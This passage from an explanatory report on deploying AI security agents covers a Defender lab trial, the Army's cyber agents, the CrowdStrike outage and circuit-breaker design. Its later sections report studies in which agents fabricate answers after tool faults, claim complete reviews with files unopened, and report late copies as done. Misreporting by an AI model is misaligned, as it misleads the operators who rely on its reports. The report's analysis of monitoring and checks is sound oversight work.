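A month later, two of the same researchers, Prinos and Brush (2026), tried the design against a commercial product in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They set up eight computers as a small company network, protected them with Microsoft Defender, and attacked them with NodeZero. The defending agent could switch any of 26 Defender settings to block, log only, or off, although some settings didn't support all three options.

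No person approved the agent's choices. Before each change, code checked that the agent had used only settings from the catalogue, stayed within that round's budget and not raised the attacker's calculated payoff. If a choice failed, the code substituted the next-best option that passed, or ended the experiment if none did. The experiment also ended after ten rounds or if any stage produced an error.

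Prinos and Brush compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco. Over nine days they ran eight trials, with 16 rounds of changes and 20 test attacks. In six of the trials, the agents settled on the same three settings. Prinos and Brush also found it hard to measure what the agents had achieved.

Defender's automatic response system, which the agents couldn't control, made nearly all of the blocks, so comparing the agents by total blocks would have been misleading. The settings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose accounted for 1.8% of blocks in its trials, and those that Foundation-Sec-8B chose accounted for 0.7%. In the last pair of trials, Defender blocked 926 actions when Foundation-Sec-8B had only proposed leaving one protection off, and 42 over two test attacks when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had switched on three protections.

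The logs were also misleading. One of the chosen rules is supposed to stop attackers from stealing passwords out of a computer's memory, but Defender reports its activity at most once an hour for each process. NodeZero tried to steal passwords this way 370 times. The logs show the rule firing 55 times, mostly on Windows' own processes and never within a minute of a matching attempt. The rule may have stopped attacks that were never logged, although the logs make it look as if it misses attackers and interferes with normal work.

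Defender's behaviour also changed during the experiment. In a test attack on 18 May, before any agent had changed a setting, its automatic system blocked 111 actions. On 20 May, with the same lab and configuration, it blocked 991. Alerts left over from earlier runs may explain part of the increase, because they make Defender treat a computer as riskier. The researchers only began clearing these alerts fully after the second pair of trials. A before-and-after comparison is therefore nearly worthless, since the number of blocked actions rose ninefold without any action by an agent.

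These findings weaken the May result. A calculation on an attack graph needs an estimate of how well each setting stops each kind of attack, and the lab test shows that this is hard to estimate. Prinos and Brush recommend adjusting such estimates to match observations. Their lab had only one attacker and one security product, but the unflattering results make the paper more credible than the company's announcement.

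The researchers also couldn't measure how often the agents' settings would have blocked a clerk or a nurse, because nobody worked on the eight computers. A hospital would worry about this error most.

### Thirty days of logging before blocking

Microsoft already has a procedure for finding that error. According to Prinos and Brush, it advises customers to start every such rule in audit mode, a form of shadow mode in which Defender records what the rule would have blocked but lets the activity continue. Staff study the false alarms for 30 days, add exceptions for the organisation's own software and only then switch to blocking. This procedure would probably have shown that the password rule tended to fire on Windows itself before the rule could interrupt anyone.

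Thirty days covers one monthly payroll run but not the annual accounts. A hospital could extend the period for computers whose use changes with the season.

The agents in the lab were not required to use audit mode, but using it left them more of their budget. Prinos and Brush gave them a budget of 0.66 per round for changing rules. Switching a rule from off to logging used 0.02, and switching it from logging to blocking used 0.20, for a total of 0.22. Going straight from off to blocking used 0.33. In all four of its trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its entire first budget to switch two protections straight to blocking. In one trial, Foundation-Sec-8B logged two rules before blocking them, but only for one round, which lasted hours instead of 30 days.

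This did no harm in a lab without users, but it shows that discouraging a risky shortcut doesn't rule it out. An organisation that wants 30 days of logging before a block should have its code reject any earlier request to block.

### The US Army's agents

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that agents built for defence have less autonomy than those built for attack, often because they need human approval. The US Army follows this pattern. In a February training exercise, soldiers used AI tools only to help with planning and reviewed everything the tools produced (Hull, 2026, *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training*).

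In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or host analyst. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents* reported that by August, 17 units of agents were searching the Defense Department's network every day. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that humans still made every decision about risk.

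US Army Cyber Command's agents first worked in a sandbox and gradually moved onto the Army's part of the network. They must pass the command's job qualification before they get a supervised mission, according to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board then decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised, but that in October all of the work still had a human in the loop. The Army hadn't yet decided which responses to an attack it would let agents carry out.

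Eubank has given no error rate. He said in October that none of the agents had strayed, and that people check the agents' work daily and retrain the agents after mistakes. He also said that an agent can do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so even if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, one person would need more than twelve working days to check two days of output. So the daily checks must cover only a sample, involve several people per agent, or be much faster than that.

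The Army has published a figure for a different system, an AI monitoring platform called Panoptic Junction, which uses a network's structure and threat intelligence to select what to monitor. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) says the prototype detected 87% of malicious activity and that in August 2025 the command was expanding it into a 12-month pilot. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that in October 2026 the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, put the rate at roughly 90%. Neither report gives the number of tests. If the prototype had faced 100 attacks, the margin of error on its 87% would be about seven percentage points, so the higher figure may not reflect any improvement.

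A security team needs to know a detector's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security operations centres, the teams that handle an organisation's alerts, which found 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% came from real attacks. At that rate, 100,000 alerts would include ten real ones, and a detector with an 87% detection rate would catch about nine. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless alerts, staff would have to check about 1,000 false alarms to find those nine. If it flagged 0.01%, they would have to check only about ten.

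The false-alarm rate matters more once an agent acts on what it detects, because it could disconnect a working computer, whereas a false alarm from Panoptic Junction wastes an analyst's time. In October, the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for Project Griffin, a $2.6 million pilot of agents that help defenders neutralise threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

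### What would have earned an agent more authority

Only Malik describes rules for both promotion and demotion, and even those have no published thresholds.

| Trial | What earns more authority | What reduces or ends it | Threshold published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik's cloud network | Good results on five measures for a minimum period | Too many failures, or a pattern of engineers overriding the agents | None |
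| Prinos and Brush's lab | Nothing: authority stays the same throughout | Any error, no acceptable change left, or ten rounds | Yes, for stopping only |
| The Army's agents | Job qualification, then a board's decision | Retraining after a mistake, with no stated loss of authority | None |
| Panoptic Junction | The Army expanded it after the prototype's 87%, with no stated target | Not stated | None |

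Malik's five measures are the share of incidents resolved correctly, the time taken, the share of unnecessary or wrong actions, how often the system rolls back a change, and how often people override the agents. The agents move from advice to unsupervised action in stages much like the hospital's, though Malik adds one in which they can refine their own procedures. If failures in one category pass a limit, the agents lose authority in that category only, and if failures rise everywhere, the whole system can return to giving advice. This is close to what the six cyber agencies recommend, and an organisation could adopt it by setting its own numerical thresholds.

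The override rate is an unreliable measure once agents act without human involvement, because almost nobody is there to override them and the rate falls even if their decisions get worse. Engineers would have to keep reviewing a random sample of the agents' work to make the rate meaningful. The sample would also show whether the verification agent was missing failures.

The Army is considering a different reason to give agents more authority. Breaking Defense reported that, after a wargame with technology executives, Pugh suggested a "risk continuum", under which people might supervise agents less closely during a conflict than in peacetime. The wargame used a hypothetical attack in 2027, so it provided no evidence about how agents perform. Waiting for approval does more harm when attacks arrive faster than people can read about them, so the best balance between supervision and speed shifts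 during a war, even though agents make no fewer mistakes then.

A hospital could apply the same idea to ransomware by writing two sets of limits before the pilot starts. The agent might isolate two laptops at a time on a normal day and ten during a confirmed outbreak. A person should have to declare the outbreak, because an attacker could otherwise trigger the higher limit with a flood of fake alerts and use the hospital's own agent to disconnect its staff.

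## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its security software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted emergency call systems. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion, according to *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a hearing held in September 2024.

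The outage involved conventional software, not an AI agent. Mark Green, the committee's chairman, asked whether AI had decided to launch the update, and CrowdStrike's witness, Adam Meyers, said it had not. The case is still useful for anyone deploying agents because the outage happened even though CrowdStrike already released its software in stages and had a long clean record.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Counting crash reports would give too low a number, because Microsoft collects only a sample, from customers who choose to send them.

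### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's software receives two kinds of update: new versions of the program, which contain code, and smaller files of rules describing the behaviour the program should look for. The company calls the second kind Rapid Response Content, and was sending out 10 to 12 of these updates a day.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to version 7.11 of the program, released in February 2024. That version added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. Its definition listed 21 fields that a rule could check, but the code supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value in field 21, because the program then didn't need to read that field. This was true of all the rules CrowdStrike used in testing and of the first four it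 sent to customers, in March and April.

One of the two rules that CrowdStrike sent on 19 July did check field 21. The company's validation software also worked from the definition with 21 fields, so it passed the rule. On customers' computers, the program tried to read a value beyond the end of the list. This code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code can't fail and restart as an application can.

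Like the verification agent in Malik's cloud network, the validation software could miss an error because it relied on the same wrong assumption as the work it was checking.

CrowdStrike also relied on its record of successful releases, which its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives as one reason for sending out the new rules. But by the method used for the hospital's pilot, four releases without a failure only support an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate. Even that bound assumes the fifth release resembled the first four, and the fifth was the first to use field 21.

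### Why crashed computers couldn't fetch the correction

CrowdStrike distributed the faulty file for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Computers that were switched off or offline throughout that time were not affected, nor were Macs and Linux machines. CrowdStrike published its first alert three minutes after withdrawing the file.

Withdrawing the faulty file did little for computers that already had it. CrowdStrike's program loads early in startup to catch malware that does the same, so an affected computer could restart, load the file and crash again before downloading the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) recommended plugging the computer into a wired network before restarting, because it would connect much faster than over Wi-Fi and might download the corrected version before crashing.

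If that failed, somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, a limited form of Windows for repairs, and delete the file by hand. A computer with an encrypted disk might also need a recovery key. If all 2,000 of the hospital's computers had crashed and each repair took 15 minutes, the work would have taken 500 hours, or 50 hours for each of ten technicians. It would have taken longer if the recovery keys were stored on a server that had also crashed.

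CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they make the recovery look faster than it was. For example, if half of all installations had crashed, 3% of the total still offline would mean that 6% of the crashed computers had not recovered.

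### The updates that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in steps, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to run the latest version or either of the two before it, and could choose differently for different groups of computers.

A hospital that kept its ward computers two versions behind on CrowdStrike's software for safety would still have received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else, because content updates went to all customers in one session and bypassed the settings that delayed new versions. Any version from 7.11 onwards could crash.

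Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CrowdStrike hadn't treated content updates as code because they were "strictly configuration information". The distinction is reasonable for a programmer, but it's a poor guide to which updates need a staged rollout. The file crashed millions of computers by changing what the code on them did.

The remedy wasn't new either. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, pointed out that the security company Symantec had crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally, moved code out of the kernel and built a way to restore computers to a working state automatically.

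### What a first stage of 1% would have done

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, and stopped there, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But a first stage only helps if it lasts long enough for somebody to notice the crashes.

Suppose the release has three stages, covering 1%, 10% and finally all of the computers, and that noticing the problem and withdrawing the file takes 78 minutes, as it did in July. The table shows how many computers could receive the file in that time.

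| Length of each stage | Stage reached by minute 78 | Computers that could crash |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | All | 8.5 million |
| 60 minutes | 10% | 850,000 |
| 2 hours | 1% | 85,000 |

With stages of 30 minutes, the vendor could follow a careful-looking procedure and still crash almost everything.

A smaller outage might have taken longer to notice if CrowdStrike had waited for complaints, since a hundredth as many customers would have called. A count of all the computers online might also have missed it, because losing 1% of them is no more than the change CrowdStrike normally sees from week to week.

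The vendor has to monitor the first stage separately. Suppose 1% of the 85,000 computers in that stage, or 850, normally stop reporting in any 15 minutes because people close laptops or lose their connections. A rule that blocks the next stage when 5%, or 4,250, stop reporting would rarely trigger on an ordinary day, but would trigger soon after a file like July's arrived. A computer that keeps crashing may never manage to send a report, so the rule has to count the computers that stop reporting.

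Two hours would therefore have been enough to reveal this fault, if the computers in the first stage were switched on. The file went out just after midnight in New York, when many office computers are off. A first stage of American office computers might have looked healthy until morning, so it would need to last a full day or include machines that run all night.

CrowdStrike could probably have found this fault with a single test computer, since the file was likely to crash any Windows machine running an affected version of CrowdStrike's software. The company now tests every new rule before release instead of relying on a test of the first rule of each type.

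### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault within days by making its program check the length of the list before reading from it. The broader changes concern how it releases content, how much control customers have and how computers recover.

By September 2024, CrowdStrike was releasing content updates in rings, or successively larger groups of computers. Updates went first to its own computers, then to those of early adopters, then to everyone else's. After each step, the company waited to collect data on the update's effects, and it could roll the update back. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a new distribution system that automates the rings and uses measurements of system health to guide them. It doesn't specify how long a ring lasts or how many crashes would stop a release, both of which a customer would need to know to judge the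 system.

Microsoft wants the same from other vendors. Under the practices it has set out with them, vendors must release every security product update gradually, in deployment rings, and monitor the rollout.

Customers can now join the early adopters, wait for general release, delay further or decline content updates. By July 2025 they could also set separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or hold a group of computers on one content version. The hospital could update the IT department's laptops first, the finance office next and the wards last. CrowdStrike can't override these choices, according to Meyers, so a hospital that delays its updates has to be ready to speed them up in an emergency.

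The third change addresses the need for manual repairs. By July 2025, CrowdStrike's software could detect that a Windows or Mac computer was crashing repeatedly and automatically switch it to a safe mode. In 2024, this might have let a computer recover after a few restarts, without a technician's visit. But the company doesn't specify which protections still work in that mode. If most are off, the computer fails open, and an attacker who can make it crash several times can weaken its defences.

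Microsoft (2024) announced a separate feature called Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators send a fix through Windows Update to a computer that can't start. Microsoft planned to offer it to volunteer testers in early 2025. It would help even if the security software were too broken to recover on its own.

Microsoft also planned a private preview in July 2025 of a way to run security products outside the kernel, so that a crash in one would be less likely to take down the computer. CrowdStrike said that month that it would consider such features as they matured, but that kernel access remained critical because attackers operate there too. All of CrowdStrike's descriptions of its new controls date from July 2025 or earlier, so customers in October 2026 would need to check how the current product behaves.

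### The case for sending updates quickly

Staging leaves some computers without an update's protection while they wait for it. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), Meyers argues that attackers are doing damage sooner and sooner after entering a network. He also compares CrowdStrike's customers to a vaccinated population, because an attack on one of them yields information that protects the rest. On that view, holding an update back for a day leaves the rest exposed to an attack that CrowdStrike already knows how to detect. According to *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, customers who pause content updates entirely will find that their software keeps working but becomes less effective over time.

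This objection is stronger than the July outage makes it look, because staging delays every update and outages like that one are rare. At 11 updates a day, CrowdStrike would send about 40,000 in ten years. If staging prevented one outage of 8.4 million crashes in that time, it would prevent an average of 210 crashes per update. If an intrusion is no worse than a crash, staging would be worthwhile as long as the delay let attackers into fewer than 210 extra computers per update. If an intrusion is 100 times worse, which is plausible when it can lead to ransomware across a hospital, the limit drops to about two.

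Even two is probably more than a delay of a few hours would cause for most updates. The delay matters only if an attacker uses the new technique during those hours against a computer that hasn't received the update, and gets past its other protections. CrowdStrike's program also contains machine-learning models that work separately from the content files, so a computer without the new rules still has some protection.

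The July file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a few hours' delay would have done very little harm. A rule against an attack already spreading through hospitals is more urgent, and the vendor could reasonably move it through the rings in an hour instead of a day. But even an urgent rule should go through the first ring, because a test of even a few minutes can catch a file that crashes every computer.

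Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, said the US cyber security agency CISA had seen attackers exploit the outage for phishing, in which they trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

A different problem arises if customers all choose to wait. If every hospital puts its ward computers in the last ring, the first real test of an update alongside medical software happens on all the wards at once. A hospital can avoid this by putting one spare ward computer, with the usual medical software, in an early ring.

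### Why a clean first stage says less about an agent

The fault in the July file was easy for a first stage to catch, because it crashed computers in the same way soon after the file arrived. An AI agent can behave differently on each machine, because the alerts differ, and on each run, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Its faults may not show up in the first stage.

Small first stages also produce evidence slowly. A stage with 1% of the hospital's work produces only 20 actions a day, so collecting the pilot's 6,000 clean runs would take 300 days instead of three. If the hospital promotes the new version after two clean hours, it has ruled out little more than an immediate disaster. The stage is still useful because it limits the damage from faults that show up quickly.

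Changes to an agent also have more ways to bypass the stages. The hospital might stage each new version of the harness, yet let a new model, an edited instruction, a revised tool description or a new threat list reach the agent everywhere at once. Most of these look like configuration, as CrowdStrike's file did, but any of them can change which laptops the agent isolates. The hospital should send all of them through the same stages as code, and keep the previous set so that staff can restore it without the agent's help.

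## Circuit breakers: stopping after a set number of failures

A staged rollout limits how many computers a faulty update can reach, but an agent can also start failing when nobody has changed anything. A circuit breaker covers that case by halting the agent after repeated failures.

### From house wiring to software

When houses first had electricity, people plugged too many appliances into one circuit. Doubling the current in a wire quadruples the heat it produces, and Michael Nygard writes in O'Reilly's *Circuit Breaker*, an extract from his book *Release It!*, that the wires sometimes got hot enough to catch fire. A fuse prevents this by burning out first. Circuit breakers, which came later, commonly use an electromagnet to open the circuit, so people can reset and reuse them, according to Particular Software's *Protect your software with the circuit breaker design pattern*.

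Nygard's book, published in 2007 according to *Circuit breaker* (toolkit-v2.pages.dev), applied the idea to programs that call other programs. If a hospital's booking system requests a name from the staff directory and the directory hangs, the booking system waits. After enough of these requests, it runs out of connections and fails too. A breaker between the two returns an immediate error after the first few failures, which gives the directory time to recover.

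### The algorithm in steps

*Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives code for a simple breaker that trips after five timeouts in a row. The hospital could put the same algorithm around its security agent and treat each alert as one task:

1. While the breaker is closed, the harness passes every alert to the agent. Each failure adds one to a counter, and each success sets the counter back to zero.
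2. When the counter reaches the threshold, say five, the breaker opens. The harness gives the agent no more alerts, suspends its power to isolate laptops and messages the on-call person.
3. The breaker stays open for a fixed waiting time, say 15 minutes.
4. The breaker is then half-open, and the harness gives the agent a test task.
5. If the agent passes, the counter returns to zero and the breaker closes. If it fails, the waiting time starts again.

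The terms "open" and "closed" come from electricity, where current flows only through a closed circuit. An open breaker therefore blocks the agent's work, but activity on the hospital's network continues with nobody watching. In failsafe terms, the hospital's protection has "failed open".

In ordinary software, the test is the next real request. A real alert makes a poor test for a security agent because nobody knows the right answer yet. A planted alert with a known answer is better, and the agent's account should stay suspended until the agent passes. A broken agent can also pass a single test by luck. An agent that fails 90% of its tasks passes one test in ten, so with a test every 15 minutes it would return to work after two and a half hours on average. If the hospital requires two passes out of three, the broken agent passes only 3% of the time, while an agent with a normal failure rate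 of 20% passes 90% of the time.

A person has to reset a household breaker, which gives them a chance to fix the cause of the overload first. The article on Fowler's site recommends software breakers that reset themselves, but it also says operations staff should be able to trip or reset them. The hospital could use automatic resets for faults in outside services, which usually end without intervention, and manual resets when the agent's own output tripped the breaker. The agent should never be able to reset the breaker itself.

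Requiring a person to reset the breaker is useful only if that person investigates first. According to the software vendor Hyrax, Anthropic found that people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session with its coding agent, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests for approval. An on-call technician who has seen many false trips will probably also reset the breaker without investigating.

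### What AWS recommends for agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes the Agentic AI Lens, a guide to running agents. Its chapter *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends an "automatic cutoff" for every external service that an agent depends on. The system records each service as healthy, degraded or open (cut off) in a fast data store that every agent can read. The chapter's example thresholds are errors in 50% of calls within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, and its example recovery test is one attempt every 30 seconds.

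These numbers suit a busy service better than the hospital's agent. The agent takes about 2,000 actions a day, or 1.4 a minute, so a 60-second window often contains a single action. If that action fails, the error share is 100%. The hospital would need to add a minimum number of calls or use a longer window.

AWS also recommends fallbacks, such as switching to another model when the usual one is unavailable, and telling users when quality has dropped. This is sensible for a chatbot, but a security agent's replacement model hasn't been through the pilot, so it should start with less authority, such as only giving advice.

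AWS's cutoffs sit between the agent and its tools. They stop the agent from calling a directory that has failed, but if the agent itself malfunctions while the directory is working, its calls still go through. The hospital therefore needs a second breaker around the agent itself, with a threshold that has to be calculated.

### How often a working agent trips the breaker

Suppose one alert in five ends in failure on a normal day because a lookup times out or the harness rejects a badly formed answer. That rate is far higher than the error rates in the pilot, but most of these failures do no harm beyond sending the alert to a person. Some will occur in a row by chance and trip the breaker.

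Let E(k) be the average number of tasks until k failures in a row, and p the chance that any one task fails. To get k in a row, the agent first has to get k − 1 in a row and then take one more task. With probability p that task fails too and the breaker trips. Otherwise the count starts again from zero:

E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(k)

Solving this for E(k) gives E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1)/p. Starting from E(0) = 0, the general result is

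E(k) = (p⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1 − p)

For p = 0.2, the values for one to five failures in a row are 5, 30, 155, 780 and 3,905. The table converts them to time at the agent's rate of 400 alerts a day, or one every 3.6 minutes.

| Failure rate | Average time to three in a row | Average time to five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (normal) | 155 alerts, 9 hours | 3,905 alerts, 10 days |
| 50% (half broken) | 14 alerts, 50 minutes | 62 alerts, 3.7 hours |
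| 90% (broken) | 3.7 alerts, 13 minutes | 6.9 alerts, 25 minutes |

Raising the threshold from three to five reduces false trips from two or three a day to one in ten days, but a broken agent works for about 12 minutes longer before it stops. The trade is worthwhile because each failure added to the threshold multiplies the time between false trips by about five, while a broken agent runs for only another task or two. The higher threshold does more harm when an agent is half-broken, because that agent runs for almost three more hours.

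The best threshold depends on the failure rate the hospital measures in its pilot. If the agent normally failed on only 1% of alerts, two failures in a row would occur by chance about every 25 days, and a threshold of two would be reasonable.

### When failures come in clusters

The formula assumes that each failure is independent of the last, which is rarely true. If the staff directory restarts every night, every lookup fails for a few minutes and the breaker trips, even though the agent is working normally.

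Even modest clustering of failures makes the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the agent still fails on 20% of alerts overall, but fails 60% of the time after a failure and 10% of the time after a success. Five failures in a row then occur about every 94 alerts instead of every 3,905, so the breaker trips four times a day. The hospital would have to raise the threshold to 13 to go more than ten days between false trips. A broken agent with a 90% failure rate would then take 29 alerts, or almost two hours, to trip the breaker.

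It is safer to replay the record from shadow mode and count how often each threshold would have tripped, because the record contains the real clusters of failures. A replay also shows what caused them. If most come from the directory, a separate breaker on the directory will remove them without making the agent's own breaker slower to trip.

Clustering can also hide a fault. If the agent starts to fail on every ward alert, 30% of the total, but handles the rest perfectly, its successes keep resetting the counter, and five failures in a row take about a day and a half to appear. A separate counter for ward alerts would trip at the fifth failure, after about an hour.

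### Counts, shares and budgets

If the breaker counts the share of failures in a window, a single success doesn't reset the count. The hospital could check the agent after every block of 20 alerts and stop it if ten or more had failed. With a normal failure rate of 20% and independent failures, this would cause a false trip about every 7,700 alerts, half as often as the rule of five in a row. It would also catch the half-broken agent after 34 alerts on average instead of 62. But it would need a full block of 20 alerts to catch the broken agent, compared with seven under the five-in-a-row rule. The hospital can run both rules to cover both cases.

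Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier (a separate model that reviews actions) can block a command. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, auto mode pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The agent then has to ask the user about each action, so it loses autonomy but keeps working, which is called graceful degradation.

Human approval, the fallback, may be weaker than the classifier it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier matched or outperformed human approval in internal and third-party tests. Pausing after a run of blocks still makes sense, because the blocks suggest that the agent has misunderstood something, and the user can correct it.

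A limit on total blocks is a poor fit for an agent that runs all day if old blocks never expire. If a classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the hospital agent's harmless actions, three blocks in a row would occur about once in a million actions, but the twentieth block would occur after about 2,000 actions, or one day's work.

An agent can go round in circles without an error, for instance by looking up the same user again and again. A limit on time, money or steps will stop it, but a limit on the number or share of failures won't. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three frameworks for building agents. In all three, the model decides whether to retry a failed tool call, and the loop ends after a fixed limit of 25 to 40 steps if the model doesn't end it sooner.

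Some developers leave such limits out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found 68 confirmed endless loops in 47 of them. None of the loops had a strong limit on the repeated step. One planner, for example, kept asking the model for a plan until the model produced one the program could read. Fewer than 1% of projects had a confirmed loop, but the scan may have missed others.

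*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests limiting an agent to a set number of steps, such as 50. It also suggests stopping the agent if it repeats the same call with the same inputs several times, or if its state has not changed for several steps. The hospital's agent normally takes five actions on an alert, so a limit of 25 would leave room for difficult alerts. A limit can cut off a long but useful investigation, so the harness should pass the agent's notes to a person when the agent reaches it.

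### What counts as a failure

The breaker can only react to events that the hospital has told the harness to count. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* divides failures into those that a retry may fix, such as a temporary outage, and those that it won't, such as a denied permission or an invalid input. Fowler's site adds that different errors can have different thresholds, such as ten for timeouts and three for failed connections. For the hospital's agent, that suggests something like this:

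| Event | Likely cause | Retry | When to trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or tool error | A slow or broken service | A few times, with growing delays | After ten in a row, for that tool only |
| Output the harness rejects | The model, or a strange alert | Once | After five alerts in a row |
| Permission denied on an approved action | A wrong setting | No | After two, for that action |
| Attempt to isolate a laptop outside the finance office | A misunderstanding or an attacker | No | At once |

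The harness should count failed alerts, not failed attempts. If it counts attempts and retries each alert four times, one unreadable alert produces five failures and trips the breaker on its own.

It should also leave out alerts that the agent refers to a person because it is unsure. The six cyber agencies want uncertain agents to make these referrals. If each referral counts as a failure, the breaker stops an agent that refers many difficult alerts within an hour but not one that guesses.

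### The agent that reports success

A circuit breaker that counts errors won't trip when an agent fails without raising one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested how often this happens by giving four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and deliberately breaking one tool in each run. Across 2,100 runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 6% to 26% of the time, depending on the model.

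Runs ended in a fabricated answer more often when the tool returned only part of the data (38%) than when it denied access (15%). When access was denied, 78% of runs ended in an honest report of failure. One agent that received partial data reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750, because it had added up only the half of the rows it received. In the hospital, an agent that receives half of a login record could likewise conclude that nobody suspicious had logged in.

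A breaker that tripped the third time an agent retried the same failing call would have caught only about 3% of these fabrications. On faults that persisted, runs with three or more such retries ended in fabrication only 7% of the time. By the percentages that Kaynar and colleagues report, those runs contain about nine of some 290 fabricated answers. Most of the runs the breaker stopped would have ended in an honest report anyway.

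The four models were not the strongest available in 2026, but newer ones have a similar problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A circuit breaker would have had no failures to count, because no tool had failed.

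The hospital therefore has to check independently whether the agent succeeded. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compared agents' reports with the actual state of a storage service. Agents built on seven models had to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds. In 56 trials without an added fault, 23 copies missed the deadline, and the agents reported 21 of those as done. They also failed to report completion for nine of the 33 copies that arrived in time. A breaker that relied on their reports would have counted 11 failures, nine of them wrongly, and missed 21 of the 23 real ones.

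Telling agents to check their own work isn't enough. In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had checked the service's state at least once. Some agents found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway, and others assumed the file had arrived because the transfer order had been accepted.

Orzechowski and colleagues then had a separate program read the state of the storage service every three seconds until the deadline, and accepted a task as complete only if that program confirmed it. Otherwise, the system waited or had the agent try again. Of 112 new trials, 109 ended in a confirmed copy and the other three were marked unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109. The check raised costs by 5% to 17% for the two models whose bills the researchers could compare. They tested only one service and two kinds of task. The program also compared the copied file's size but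 not its contents, so a corrupted copy of the right size would have passed.

For the hospital, the equivalent is to check repeatedly in Defender, until a deadline, whether the laptop is isolated. Defender's acceptance of the order is little proof of isolation, because the laptop may be switched off.

Independent checks also raise the measured failure rate. Even without an added fault, 29 of the 56 first attempts failed the check. At that rate, three failures in a row occur by chance about every 13 tasks. The hospital should add its checks before setting the threshold, or the breaker will trip often from the first day.

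A second language model that reads the agent's transcript is a weak substitute for such a check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five models as judges of customer-service agents. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from real successes, partly because confident closing messages misled them. In the storage trials, a judge made the opposite mistake, failing to accept 20 of the 33 copies that had arrived in time, though it accepted none of the late ones.

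Advani also found that false claims made up 45% to 48% of failures when only the agent could act, compared with 3% in a telecoms setting where the simulated customer could check the result. The settings also differed in other ways, so checking may not explain the whole gap.

Labels are harder to check than isolations because no device status would prove that the agent was wrong to mark an alert as harmless. The hospital can keep planting imitation intrusions after the pilot, perhaps ten a day, and give them their own counter. An agent that started marking everything as harmless would then miss five in a row within about half a day. The harness can also compare the number of rows in a login record with the number that reached the agent, which would expose the kind of truncated data that misled the agents in Kaynar's tests.

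### Retries that overload a weakened service

Retries cost time and money, and they can prolong the fault that caused them. If each request fails with probability p and the program retries up to n times, the average number of attempts is 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ. When several layers of software each apply the same rule, the numbers multiply. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives the upper limit for d layers as

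((1 − pⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − p))ᵈ

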